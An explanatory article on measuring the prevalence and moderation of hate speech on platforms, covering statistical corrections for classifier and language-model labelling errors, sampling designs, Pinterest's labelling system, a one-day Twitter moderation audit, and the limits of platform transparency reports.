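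The measured rise also depended on the word list and the filter. An earlier paper had found a rise of about 100%. Hickey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a different comparison period and to a slur about intelligence, which they left out because it often didn't target a protected group. When they replaced the toxicity score with Perspective's score for attacks on identity and excluded reposts, the rise in homophobic tweets was no longer statistically significant. Many of those tweets consisted of a username followed by a slur, which counted as hateful under one score but not the other.

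The evidence that openly hateful tweets increased in the months after the takeover is fairly strong, because it comes from several methods and doesn't depend on counting harmless mentions. It doesn't show that Musk's policies caused the rise, which began shortly before the purchase. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* points out that hateful posting dropped sharply in the summer of 2023, so a study with a later end date could have found a smaller increase.

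Twitter's claim about views is harder to check, because outsiders had no view counts from before the takeover. Hickey and colleagues used likes instead. Total likes on hateful tweets rose by 70%. Likes on ordinary tweets rose much less, but the exact increase is unclear. The study gives 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%.

The number of hateful tweets could in principle rise while total views of them fell. If the number rose by 50% and total views fell by 30%, each hateful tweet must have received about 53% fewer views on average. But likes per hateful tweet rose by 13%, so likes per view would have had to more than double. That could happen if Twitter had started showing hateful tweets only to people who enjoy them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did without the earlier view counts.

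## Correcting a prevalence estimate with human labels

If people label some of the posts, a researcher can estimate how much false alarms and misses distort the model's count, and correct the count. Several methods do this, under different assumptions. When hate speech is very rare, some of them give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A researcher who knows the measured prevalence P, the recall R and the false alarm rate F can solve for the true prevalence π:

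π = (P − F) / (R − F)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, it gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), which is exactly 5%.

That example assumes that R and F are known. In practice they are estimates from posts that people have labelled, and their errors carry over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximation for the variance of the corrected estimate:

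Var(π) ≈ [Var(P) + (1 − π)² × Var(F) + π² × Var(R)] / (R − F)²

If hate speech is rare, π² is tiny, so an error in recall has little effect on the corrected estimate, while an error in the false alarm rate has almost its full effect.

The earlier model with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 1.26% of posts when the true prevalence is 0.29%. The formula recovers the 0.29% if both rates are exact. But if people estimate the false alarm rate from 1,000 non-hateful posts, its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or 0.31 percentage points. The formula divides this error by 0.89, which raises it to 0.35 points, more than the prevalence itself. It would not be unusual to find 6 or 14 false alarms among the 1,000 posts instead of the expected 10. The corrected prevalence would be 0.74% with 6 false alarms and −0.16% with 14.

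Cutting the standard error of the false alarm rate to 0.03 points takes labelling about 110,000 non-hateful posts. Estimating recall takes far fewer labels. With 100 hateful posts, the standard error of recall is 3 points, which adds only about 0.01 points to the error of the corrected prevalence.

The correction is unnecessary if people can label 110,000 posts. Labelling that many random posts and counting the hateful ones would give a standard error of 0.016 points, about half that of the corrected estimate with the same number of labels.

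Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the model labels an unlimited number of posts. If the model is equally accurate on hateful and non-hateful posts, the correction doesn't help at any prevalence unless the model is right at least 85% of the time. Even at 99% accuracy, the correction helps only if the prevalence is above about 1%. At a prevalence of 0.29% and a recall of 90%, it helps only if the false alarm rate is below about 0.2%.

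### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false alarm rate. It works as follows for the same 1,000 posts:

1. The model labels all 1,000 posts and flags 78, or 7.8%.
2. The researcher draws 200 of the posts at random, and people label them.
3. The researcher subtracts the model's share of hateful posts in this sample from the people's share.
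4. The researcher adds that difference to the 7.8%.

Suppose the random sample looks like this:

| | People: hateful | People: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Model does not flag it | 3 | 179 | 182 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

People call 6% of the sample hateful and the model flags 9%, a difference of −3 points. The model flags 7.8% of the whole collection, so the corrected estimate is 4.8%. The human labels alone would have given 6%, which is too high because the sample happened to contain too many hateful posts. The sample also contained too many flagged posts, and using the model's rate for the whole collection corrects for this.

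This plain version is not always more precise than human labels alone. Its variance depends mainly on the share of posts the model mislabels, while the variance of a human count depends on the share that are hateful. In the full example, the model mislabels 4.8% of posts and 5% are hateful, so the two methods are about equally precise.

A tuned version gives the model less influence:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all posts − model's share in the sample)

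Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. For yes-or-no labels, when the model has labelled the whole collection, the best λ is the share of flagged posts that are hateful minus the share of unflagged posts that are hateful. Here that is 50% − 1.6%, or about 0.48, so the estimate is 6% − 0.48 × 1.2 points, or 5.4%. The plain version happened to be closer to the true prevalence in this sample, but the tuned version varies less from sample to sample. With this model, the tuned estimate from 200 human labels is about as precise as an estimate from 320 human labels alone.

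Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Naoki Egami and colleagues in the same year, reaches the result by predicting the human labels. The researcher first uses the 200 labelled posts to learn how likely a post is to be hateful, given the model's label and anything else known about it, such as its length or topic. With the model's label alone, the prediction is 0.5 for a flagged post and 0.016 for an unflagged one. Each post that people labelled then receives a correction:

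corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / selection probability

Every post had a 0.2 probability of being selected. A flagged post that people called hateful therefore gets 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.2 = 3, and one they called harmless gets −2. The average of these values over the collection is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, although the values make no sense as labels for single posts. In this sample the corrections cancel out and the average is 5.4%, the same as with tuned prediction-powered inference. In practice, researchers split the posts into several parts and predict the labels in each part from the human labels in the others, so that no post's own label influences its prediction.

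Because the method divides by each post's selection probability, the researcher can give some posts a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows the chance for each post. This makes the method useful for rare content.

All these corrections also remove most of the instrument uncertainty, because a different prompt would change both the model's count and its difference from the human labels. The choice of model and prompt then mainly affects the margin of error.

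### What the methods assume and how precise they are

| Method | Condition for an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The labelled posts are a random sample of the collection |
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and the false alarm rate are the same in the labelled posts and the collection; prevalence may differ |
| Prediction-powered inference | The labelled posts are a random sample of the collection |
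| Design-based supervised learning | Every post had a known chance of selection above zero |

All four also assume that the human labels are correct. A model can't be relied on to correct for an unrepresentative human sample. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested this with predictions of experimental results rather than text labels. When the composition of the human sample was skewed, adding the model's predictions gave larger errors on average than using the human data alone, however large the sample was.

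With a random sample, the methods differ considerably in precision. The next table gives their theoretical standard errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 human labels and a very large collection, again with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

| Method | Prevalence 0.29% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
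| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

If 5% of posts are hateful, any of the corrections is worth using. At 0.29%, only the tuned correction improves on using the human labels alone, and only slightly. Even that small gain is optimistic, because 1,000 random posts would contain about three hateful ones, too few to estimate λ well.

The last three rows generally come in this order. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large random sample, Rogan–Gladen always has a higher variance than plain prediction-powered inference unless the model is perfect, and that the tuned version is at least as good as either. The paper also tests the methods on people's votes between two chatbots' answers, with human votes for a tenth of the cases. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's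 share of the votes were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. In some of these tests, the models that judged the answers were little better than guessing, which widens the Rogan–Gladen intervals most because R − F is then close to zero.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested the corrections on 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They estimated how the shares of hateful, non-hateful and unclear comments on Twitter and YouTube differed from those on Reddit. They knew the right answer because they had human labels for every comment, but the corrections used only 300 of these labels in each of 2,000 trials.

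The typical error with human labels alone was 5.2 points. Plain prediction-powered inference raised it to between 5.7 and 6.3 points, depending on the language model. Design-based supervised learning lowered it to 4.8 or 4.9, about the same improvement as adding 16% to 18% more human labels. Asking the models for the probability of each category instead of a single label helped a little more.

The uncorrected estimate from Qwen3-32B was off by 3.3 points, less than any corrected estimate. But the uncorrected estimate from Claude Sonnet 5 was off by 5.5 points, and without human labels a researcher couldn't have known which model to trust. More human labels would also have reduced the error of the corrected estimates, but not of the uncorrected ones.

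### Sampling rare posts

If few posts are hateful, it helps to check a larger share of the posts that seem likely to be hateful, provided that the estimate corrects for this oversampling. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% of tweets that a classifier scored highest.

Suppose a collection has a million posts, of which 2,900 are hateful, and half of the hateful posts are among the 3.2% with the highest scores. The 32,000 high-score posts then contain 1,450 hateful ones, and so do the 968,000 low-score posts. People can label 10,000 posts in total.

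| Posts that people label | Hateful posts they can expect to find | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 29 | 0.054 points |
| 5,000 high-score and 5,000 low-score | 234 | 0.054 points |
| 1,500 high-score and 8,500 low-score | 81 | 0.044 points |
| 10,000 high-score | 453 | not meaningful, because half the hate speech is out of reach |

Suppose people label 1,500 of the 32,000 posts in the high-score group and find 68 hateful, and label 8,500 of the 968,000 posts in the low-score group and find 13. Dividing each group's size by its number of labels gives a weight of about 21.3 for each labelled high-score post and 113.9 for each labelled low-score post. The estimate is 68 × 21.3 + 13 × 113.9, or about 2,930 hateful posts, which is 0.29% of the million posts. Without the weights, the estimate would be 81 in 10,000, or 0.81%.

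If the labels were divided equally, people would find eight times as many hateful posts as with random sampling, but the estimate would be no more precise. Only seven or eight of those posts would come from the low-score group, and each would stand for 194 posts, so finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate. Most labels therefore have to go to low-score posts. If people skipped those posts, the estimate would be 0.145%, and they could not tell from the data that half the hate speech was missing.

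The best of these designs gives an estimate as precise as one from a random sample of nearly 15,000 posts. The reduction in labelling is useful but modest, and a better classifier would reduce it further, because this one leaves half the hateful posts in the low-score group.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest uses score-based sampling and a language model to measure prevalence every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It had been running for over a year in several policy areas, which they don't name, so it is unclear whether hate speech is among them. Like Meta, they define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content.

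Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. In normal operation ν and γ are both 1. An item with a score of 0.5 is then about fifty times as likely to be sampled as one with the same views and a score of 0.01, and it counts about one-fiftieth as much in the estimate. The small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance of selection. New items without a score get the day's median score.

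At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled images, videos and text according to a written policy. Before Pinterest starts publishing figures for a policy area, the model's prevalence estimate must be within a set tolerance of an estimate based on the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on updated sets of expert-labelled items to detect changes in its accuracy.

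Random checks matter because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky items. If it does, an average error rate from a convenient test set would be wrong for a prevalence figure that counts views. People can get the error rates that affect this figure by checking items drawn by the same method as the prevalence sample and applying the same weights.

Dobi and colleagues also calculate how sensitive the prevalence estimate is to labelling errors. If violating content receives 0.1% of views, a model with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives an estimate of 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. With 50% recall and the same false alarm rate, the estimate would be 0.15%. They therefore write prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and distrust sudden rises until experts have checked the items that contributed most.

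Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction if the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or if the model's bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to very rare content. At a measured prevalence of 0.29%, the limit would be a false alarm rate of 0.029%, or only about three false alarms per 10,000 harmless items.

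At the same labelling cost, the system's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. That range accounts only for sampling error, and the researchers say changes in topics and labelling quality often matter more from day to day.

In a simulation with 300,000 items and 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. With too heavy a reliance on the score (γ = 4), a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1 because a few items with extreme weights dominated the estimate. Making the scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but did not bias the estimate.

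The evidence on the model's labels is less complete. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, but the share of violations it found was 5 points lower. Pinterest doesn't publish the absolute error rates or the prevalence figures, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the measured prevalence comes from false alarms.

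### When the human labels are wrong

A majority vote of three human reviewers at Pinterest was measurably better than a single reviewer, so single human labels contain errors too. Every correction treats human labels as the truth. If the true prevalence is 0.29% and people recognise 90% of hateful posts but wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless posts as hateful, a large sample labelled by people will give 0.36%, and so will a model's count corrected with those labels.

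Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a two-stage correction. Ordinary labellers label a random sample of the posts, and an expert relabels some of them. The expert's labels correct the ordinary labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. The expert can check a larger share of the posts on which the labellers disagreed, but must also check some on which they agreed, because mistakes that both labellers made would otherwise go unnoticed. If the expert checks one in five of the agreed posts, each label the expert overturns counts as five.

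They tested this on simulated collections of 50,000 items with a true prevalence of about 43%. Two people labelled a tenth of the items, and in the scenario meant to be realistic, an expert reviewed a quarter of those. The standard correction used the labellers' majority vote, and its 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only 57% of the time. The two-stage method's intervals contained it 95% of the time.

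The majority vote's prevalence estimates were at least as accurate as the two-stage method's. Its typical error was 1.6 points, against 1.7 for the two-stage method, and 2.3 against 3.4 in the hardest scenario. It used many more labels, which made up for their lower quality. Its main fault was that it gave far too small a margin of error.

Errors were much larger for comparisons. When Chew and Williams estimated how strongly the label was related to another variable, methods that relied on the model's labels or on unreviewed human labels gave results 41% to 85% too small. They found a milder form of the problem in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, where the standard correction understated the difference between logged-in and anonymous users by almost a quarter, while the two-stage method was nearly unbiased.

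The two-stage method treats the expert's labels as correct. If the expert's definition of hate speech differs from the study's, the corrected prevalence estimate will reflect the expert's definition.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated judgements from the same model are a poor substitute for human labels. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. The models mostly repeated their mistakes, so on the main set of answers, ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

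The value of N judgements depends on ρ, the correlation between two judgements of the same item:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

At a correlation of 0.8, ten judgements are worth 1.22 and a thousand are worth 1.25.

Some statistical methods estimate a model's error rates from its repeated answers, without human labels. When Zhang and Martinez used a method that assumes independent errors, its 95% intervals for the false alarm rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set. Allowing for correlation between errors helped a great deal, except where a model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

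In those difficult cases, revealing the correct labels of 5% of the items reduced the average error in prevalence from 29 points to 3. This exaggerates the benefit, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge, because they chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers roughly matched that of the whole set, which a researcher who doesn't know the prevalence can't do. The task was also quite different from labelling hate speech, so researchers should measure the correlation between repeated labels again for hate speech.

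Using a second model as the reference has a similar weakness. If it makes exactly the same mistakes on the 1,000 posts as the first, the average difference between their labels will be zero, and the "corrected" prevalence will still be 7.8%. The correction removes only the errors that the two models don't share.

### Error rates from another data set

Researchers often want to reuse error rates from an earlier study or month. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) describe this as measuring how a classifier's output relates to the true labels in one data set, then applying that relationship to another. Each correction method relies on a different property staying the same between the two data sets.

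In the earlier example of a false trend, 0.5% of posts in January were hateful and 5% were offensive, and the model flagged 1.09%. Suppose people labelled enough of January's posts to measure the model's errors exactly, and the researcher reuses those measurements in June. By then, either offensive posts have doubled to 10% or hateful posts have doubled to 1%.

| What the researcher reuses from January | More offensive posts (truth: 0.5%) | More hateful posts (truth: 1.0%) |
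|---|---|---|
| Recall and false alarm rate (Rogan–Gladen) | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Average difference between people and model (prediction-powered) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of hateful posts among flagged and among unflagged posts | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the right estimate when only the amount of hate speech has changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, in which the other methods became biased. This is its main advantage over prediction-powered inference, though its intervals are wider. But if offensive language has become more common, the model's false alarm rate rises, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rate does worst of the three. Its estimate would more than double even if the amount of hate speech hadn't changed.

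In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate prevalence when the mix of texts changes. A model's scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 are hateful. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within groups of posts, such as each language or topic. The average score then remains a good estimate of prevalence when some groups grow and others shrink. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the change, while that of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. The method also reduced bias when a language model classified political texts from four countries.

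The method works only if the share of hateful posts within each group stays the same. If the groups were posts with and without swear words, the method could still fail in the first version of June, because a smaller share of the posts with swear words would be hateful than in January. Linder and colleagues therefore recommend calibration data that cover the main ways the populations may differ.

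A new human-labelled random sample from the collection under study avoids these assumptions. A researcher who has only old human labels can calculate the prevalence under each assumption, as in the table. In the first version of June, the results would range from 0.7% to 1.1% and all be too high, so the researcher would still need new labels even if the methods agreed.

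## Designing an audit of a platform's moderation

A prevalence estimate measures how much hate speech is on a platform, but not what the platform did about it. Prevalence can be low because the platform removes most hateful posts or because its users write few of them. To judge moderation, an auditor has to know the content of each post and what the platform did with it.

### Four questions and the evidence they need

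| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the platform's model accurate? | The model's decisions on a known sample of posts, including posts it left alone, and human labels under the platform's rule |
| Does the platform enforce its rules? | Posts collected before moderation, human labels, and a later check of which posts are gone and who removed them |
| Is enforcement even across groups and languages? | The same evidence, with enough hateful posts in every group or language |
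| How much hate speech do users see? | A random sample of views, or posts with their view counts, and human labels |

Audits of the same platform can reach different answers depending on whether they measure the model's accuracy, the share of hateful posts left up or the number of people exposed to them. An accurate model is of little use if the platform acts only on the posts with the highest scores. A platform that leaves most hateful posts up may still expose few people to them if most of those posts get hardly any views.

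For the first three questions, the human labels have to follow the platform's own rule. In HateDay, about 0.7% of random tweets were hateful under a definition that included attacks on political groups. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) applied Twitter's policy to tweets from the same day and found that 0.29% were hateful. An auditor who used the broader definition would have blamed Twitter for leaving up many tweets that its rules allowed.

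Outsiders who can't see what a platform removes sometimes report posts themselves and wait for the response. Israel National News described such a test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January and February 2026 the League's researchers reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts through the ordinary reporting system, and Instagram removed 7% of these 253 items. This result can't show what share of all hate speech Instagram removes, because the researchers picked the items and decided which ones broke the rules. Reporting some harmless posts too would have shown whether Instagram distinguished them from hateful ones.

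### When one model judges another

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to use a language model's labels as the standard. The audit's result then depends on whether the auditor's model makes the same mistakes as the platform's.

Suppose a platform's model screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. It removes 80 of the hateful posts and 99 of the 9,900 others. The auditor's model has the same error rates, but its errors may or may not fall on the same posts.

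| | True figure | Audit result if errors are independent | Audit result if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful posts removed | 80% | 36% | 100% |
| Share of removals that were correct | 45% | 36% | 100% |

If the auditor's model and the platform's model make independent errors, the auditor's model flags 179 posts, of which the platform has removed only about 65, and the auditor would call the platform negligent. The auditor would find nothing to criticise in the same platform if the two models made identical errors. Both results measure how often the models agree, so neither shows which model is right.

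Auditors can solve this problem by having people label a random sample from each of four groups: posts that both models flagged, posts that only the platform's model flagged, posts that only the auditor's model flagged, and posts that neither flagged. Auditors are most likely to skip the last group because it is large and nearly all harmless. But if the two models make identical errors, that group contains all 20 hateful posts that the platform missed.

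A recent dispute about Facebook shows what is missing when people see only a model's counts. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected nearly 8 million comments on American lawmakers' Facebook posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta relaxed its policies in January 2025. An AI system flagged comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Between the two periods, the number of hateful comments it flagged rose from 6,900 to 30,000, and the number of violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

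Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's statement and the Center's could both be true, because Meta's figure is a share of views across Facebook, and abuse of politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing it. Meta also measures prevalence under its own rules, which it had rewritten to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The Center applied the same rules to both periods, which is the better way to measure a change in what people write.

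The Center's system flagged fewer than one in 200 comments as hateful, so even a false alarm rate of 0.2% would account for about 16,000 of its 36,900 flags. A constant false alarm rate can't by itself explain the fourfold rise in flags, but more comments or more ordinary swearing could explain part of it. If lawmakers received twice as many comments in the second period, for example, the share flagged as hateful only doubled. Human labels for flagged and unflagged comments from each period, along with the total number of comments in each, would show how much of the rise was real.

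### One day on Twitter

The most complete public audit of hate speech moderation, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, avoids this problem by using human labels throughout. The researchers started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours on 20 and 21 September 2022. Another team had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared. From these, the researchers drew 540,000 tweets in 12 equal samples, one for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Each sample had 30,000 tweets chosen at random and 15,000 chosen in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares.

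Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a measure similar to kappa. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. This review could correct false alarms but could not find hate speech that all three labellers had missed.

Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of tweets on average, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Users posted about 225,000 of them a day across the eight languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days.

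In February 2023, five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still available:

| Category | Tweets in the random language samples | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with threats or calls for violence | 60 | 20.0% |
| Other hateful tweets | 646 | 20.4% |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |

Of all 706 hateful tweets, 20.4% were gone, and even that figure overstates what Twitter did about hate speech. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the tweets. Another 11.8% had been deleted, but Twitter's data didn't show whether the company or the user had deleted them.

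Tweets also disappear for reasons unrelated to hate. After allowing for language and features such as retweets, the researchers found that hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than others (interval −0.4 to 5.6). Similar tweets without hate speech would therefore have disappeared about 18% of the time. In a comparison that included all the categories, scams were 29 points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

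Hate speech did have some bearing on Twitter's decisions, though. After the researchers adjusted for users' language, follower counts, activity and the content of their other tweets that day, the odds of suspension were 1.7 times as high for users whose sampled tweet was hateful as for those whose tweet was neutral. For scams and adult content, the ratio was 4.6.

Twitter didn't appear to give priority to the worst cases. Hateful tweets disappeared no more often when they called for violence or when all three labellers had called them hateful. Those with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. However, the study included only 60 tweets that called for violence, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

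The comparison between languages is even less precise. In English, 15 of 58 hateful tweets were gone (26%), and in Portuguese, 3 of 32 were (9%). The 95% intervals are about 16% to 38% and 3% to 24%, so the gap could be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a removal rate of 10% from one of 20% requires about 200 hateful tweets per language. At a prevalence of 0.29%, finding that many would require a random sample of nearly 70,000 tweets in each language.

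### What the Twitter audit could not see

The audit covers only tweets that were still online about ten minutes after posting. If Twitter had removed half the hateful tweets before then, its total removal rate would have been about 60%. To check for early removals, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group. They found 90 matches, five of them hateful, and concluded that there had been little enforcement in the first minutes. The five tweets show that Twitter missed some explicit hate speech in those minutes, but they can't be used to estimate how much it had already removed.

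Twitter's policy also allowed it to show a hateful tweet to fewer people instead of deleting it, which the researchers could not measure directly because they had no view counts. Violent tweets received no less engagement in their first ten minutes than comparable tweets, but Twitter could have limited their reach later.

Elon Musk also bought Twitter during the five months. The researchers attribute the low removal rate mainly to the previous management, which ran moderation for the first month. They found that accounts reinstated by the new owners posted none of the hateful tweets in the samples. But they checked the tweets only once, so they couldn't date the removals. Checks after a day, a week and a month would have shown how much each management removed.

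### Detection and the cost of human review

To find out whether Twitter could have done better, the researchers tested the Perspective API, GPT-5.1 and the most popular open classifiers for each language. None could have enforced the policy alone. Perspective was the best scoring model in 11 of the 12 samples, but its average precision ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. GPT-5.1, which came out after the tweets were collected, found a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more that were not hateful.

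GPT-5.1's low precision may come partly from its prompt, which defined hate speech to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and support for hateful organisations, whereas the human labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. The researchers tried only one prompt, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 could do with a definition closer to the labellers' or with other task designs.

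The classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets, since the 3.2% with the highest scores contained about half of the hateful ones. Roughly one in 22 of these tweets is hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. That proportion is far too low to justify automatic removal, but human reviewers would find many more hateful tweets by checking this group than by checking the same number at random.

To estimate how many reviewers this would take, the researchers simulated a system in which people read the highest-ranked tweets first:

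tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

They used the numbers of moderators by language that the company reported in October 2023, and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech. They also assumed that each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators reviewed each tweet, which works out to about 267 tweets a day per moderator. The ranking combined the hate score with likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes.

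With that staff, review would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers then calculated the yearly cost of doing better, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| | Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets |
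|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| All eight languages | 7.9% | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement is cheaper because two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in the first ten minutes, while 11% received four fifths of the total. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, the 1.3% for English pays for about 1,100 moderators on duty every day of the year.

The researchers point out that the cost of review is far below the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, 10% of global turnover. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not technical limits. The simulation is good evidence that much more human review was affordable. The comparison with the maximum fine is weaker, because a company will also consider how likely the fine is. If it puts the chance of the maximum fine at one in ten, the expected fine is 1% of turnover, which is less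 than the cost of review.

The simulation cautiously assumes three reviewers per tweet. With one reviewer at 200 tweets an hour, the cost for English falls to 0.2% of revenue. But the simulation also makes the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before it spreads. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure what moderation would prevent, although that engagement has already happened by the time a reviewer sees the ranking. The results therefore hold only if tweets that are popular in the first ten minutes also get most of the later attention.

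### What carries over to other platforms and to 2026

Removal rates were also low outside this one day. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that Twitter had removed 3.6% of hateful English tweets a month after they were posted in 2020, and leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. The three figures come from different methods, so they can't be used to rank the platforms.

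The 20.4% removal rate describes Twitter under rules, staff and owners that have since changed, so it shouldn't be quoted as X's rate today. It also doesn't apply to TikTok or Instagram, where much of the content is video, because the labellers saw only text. Outsiders can't easily update the figure because the study depended on data access that Twitter offered at the time.

Some of the patterns behind the number are more likely to hold elsewhere. An auditor planning a sample can expect hate speech to be rare on large platforms, offensive posts that resemble it to be more common, and a small share of posts to get most of the attention. The detection results need retesting because newer models than GPT-5.1 are available and Meta now gives language models much of the review work that the simulation assigned to people.

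### What platforms' own figures leave out

Platforms publish many figures about moderation, but few cover the posts they missed. In April 2026 TikTok published its first report under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok removed 96.3% of the content that broke its hate speech rules before any user reported it. Like Meta's proactive rate, this figure covers only content that the platform removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 hateful posts, 963 of them before a report. It removed 80% of all hateful posts if there were 1,250 in total, but 5% if there were 20,000. The proactive rate is 96.3% in both cases. A platform that ignored every user report would have a proactive rate of 100%.

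Facebook's history suggests that the second case is realistic. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in the second quarter of 2020, its systems found 95% before users reported it, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled*. By 2021 that rate was over 97%, yet the leaked documents suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year.

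Counts of removals are just as hard to interpret. Removals of hateful posts on Instagram rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million within one quarter of 2020, and a Facebook executive attributed the increase largely to better detection. An outsider who saw only the count might have thought hate speech had quadrupled.

TikTok's quarterly reports cover all its rules together. TechArena (2026) reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them automatically, with a proactive rate of 99.1%. In a later report, IT-Online gives a proactive rate of 99.3%. TikTok also reinstated 8.4 million videos, nearly 5% of the number it removed. Reinstatements are a poor measure of mistakes because many users never appeal.

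Meta measures its mistakes more directly. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has reviewers label it again. This finds wrong removals that nobody appealed, but a sample of removed posts can't contain any that Meta missed. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, the amount of content it acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. None of these is the share of hateful posts that it removes, which would be:

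share removed = correct removals / (correct removals + hateful posts still online)

Outsiders can't calculate this from Meta's reports, which give removals as a number of posts and prevalence as a share of views. Meta could estimate the number of violating posts from the views it already samples, by giving each violating view a weight of one divided by the post's total views. The estimate would leave out posts that nobody saw.

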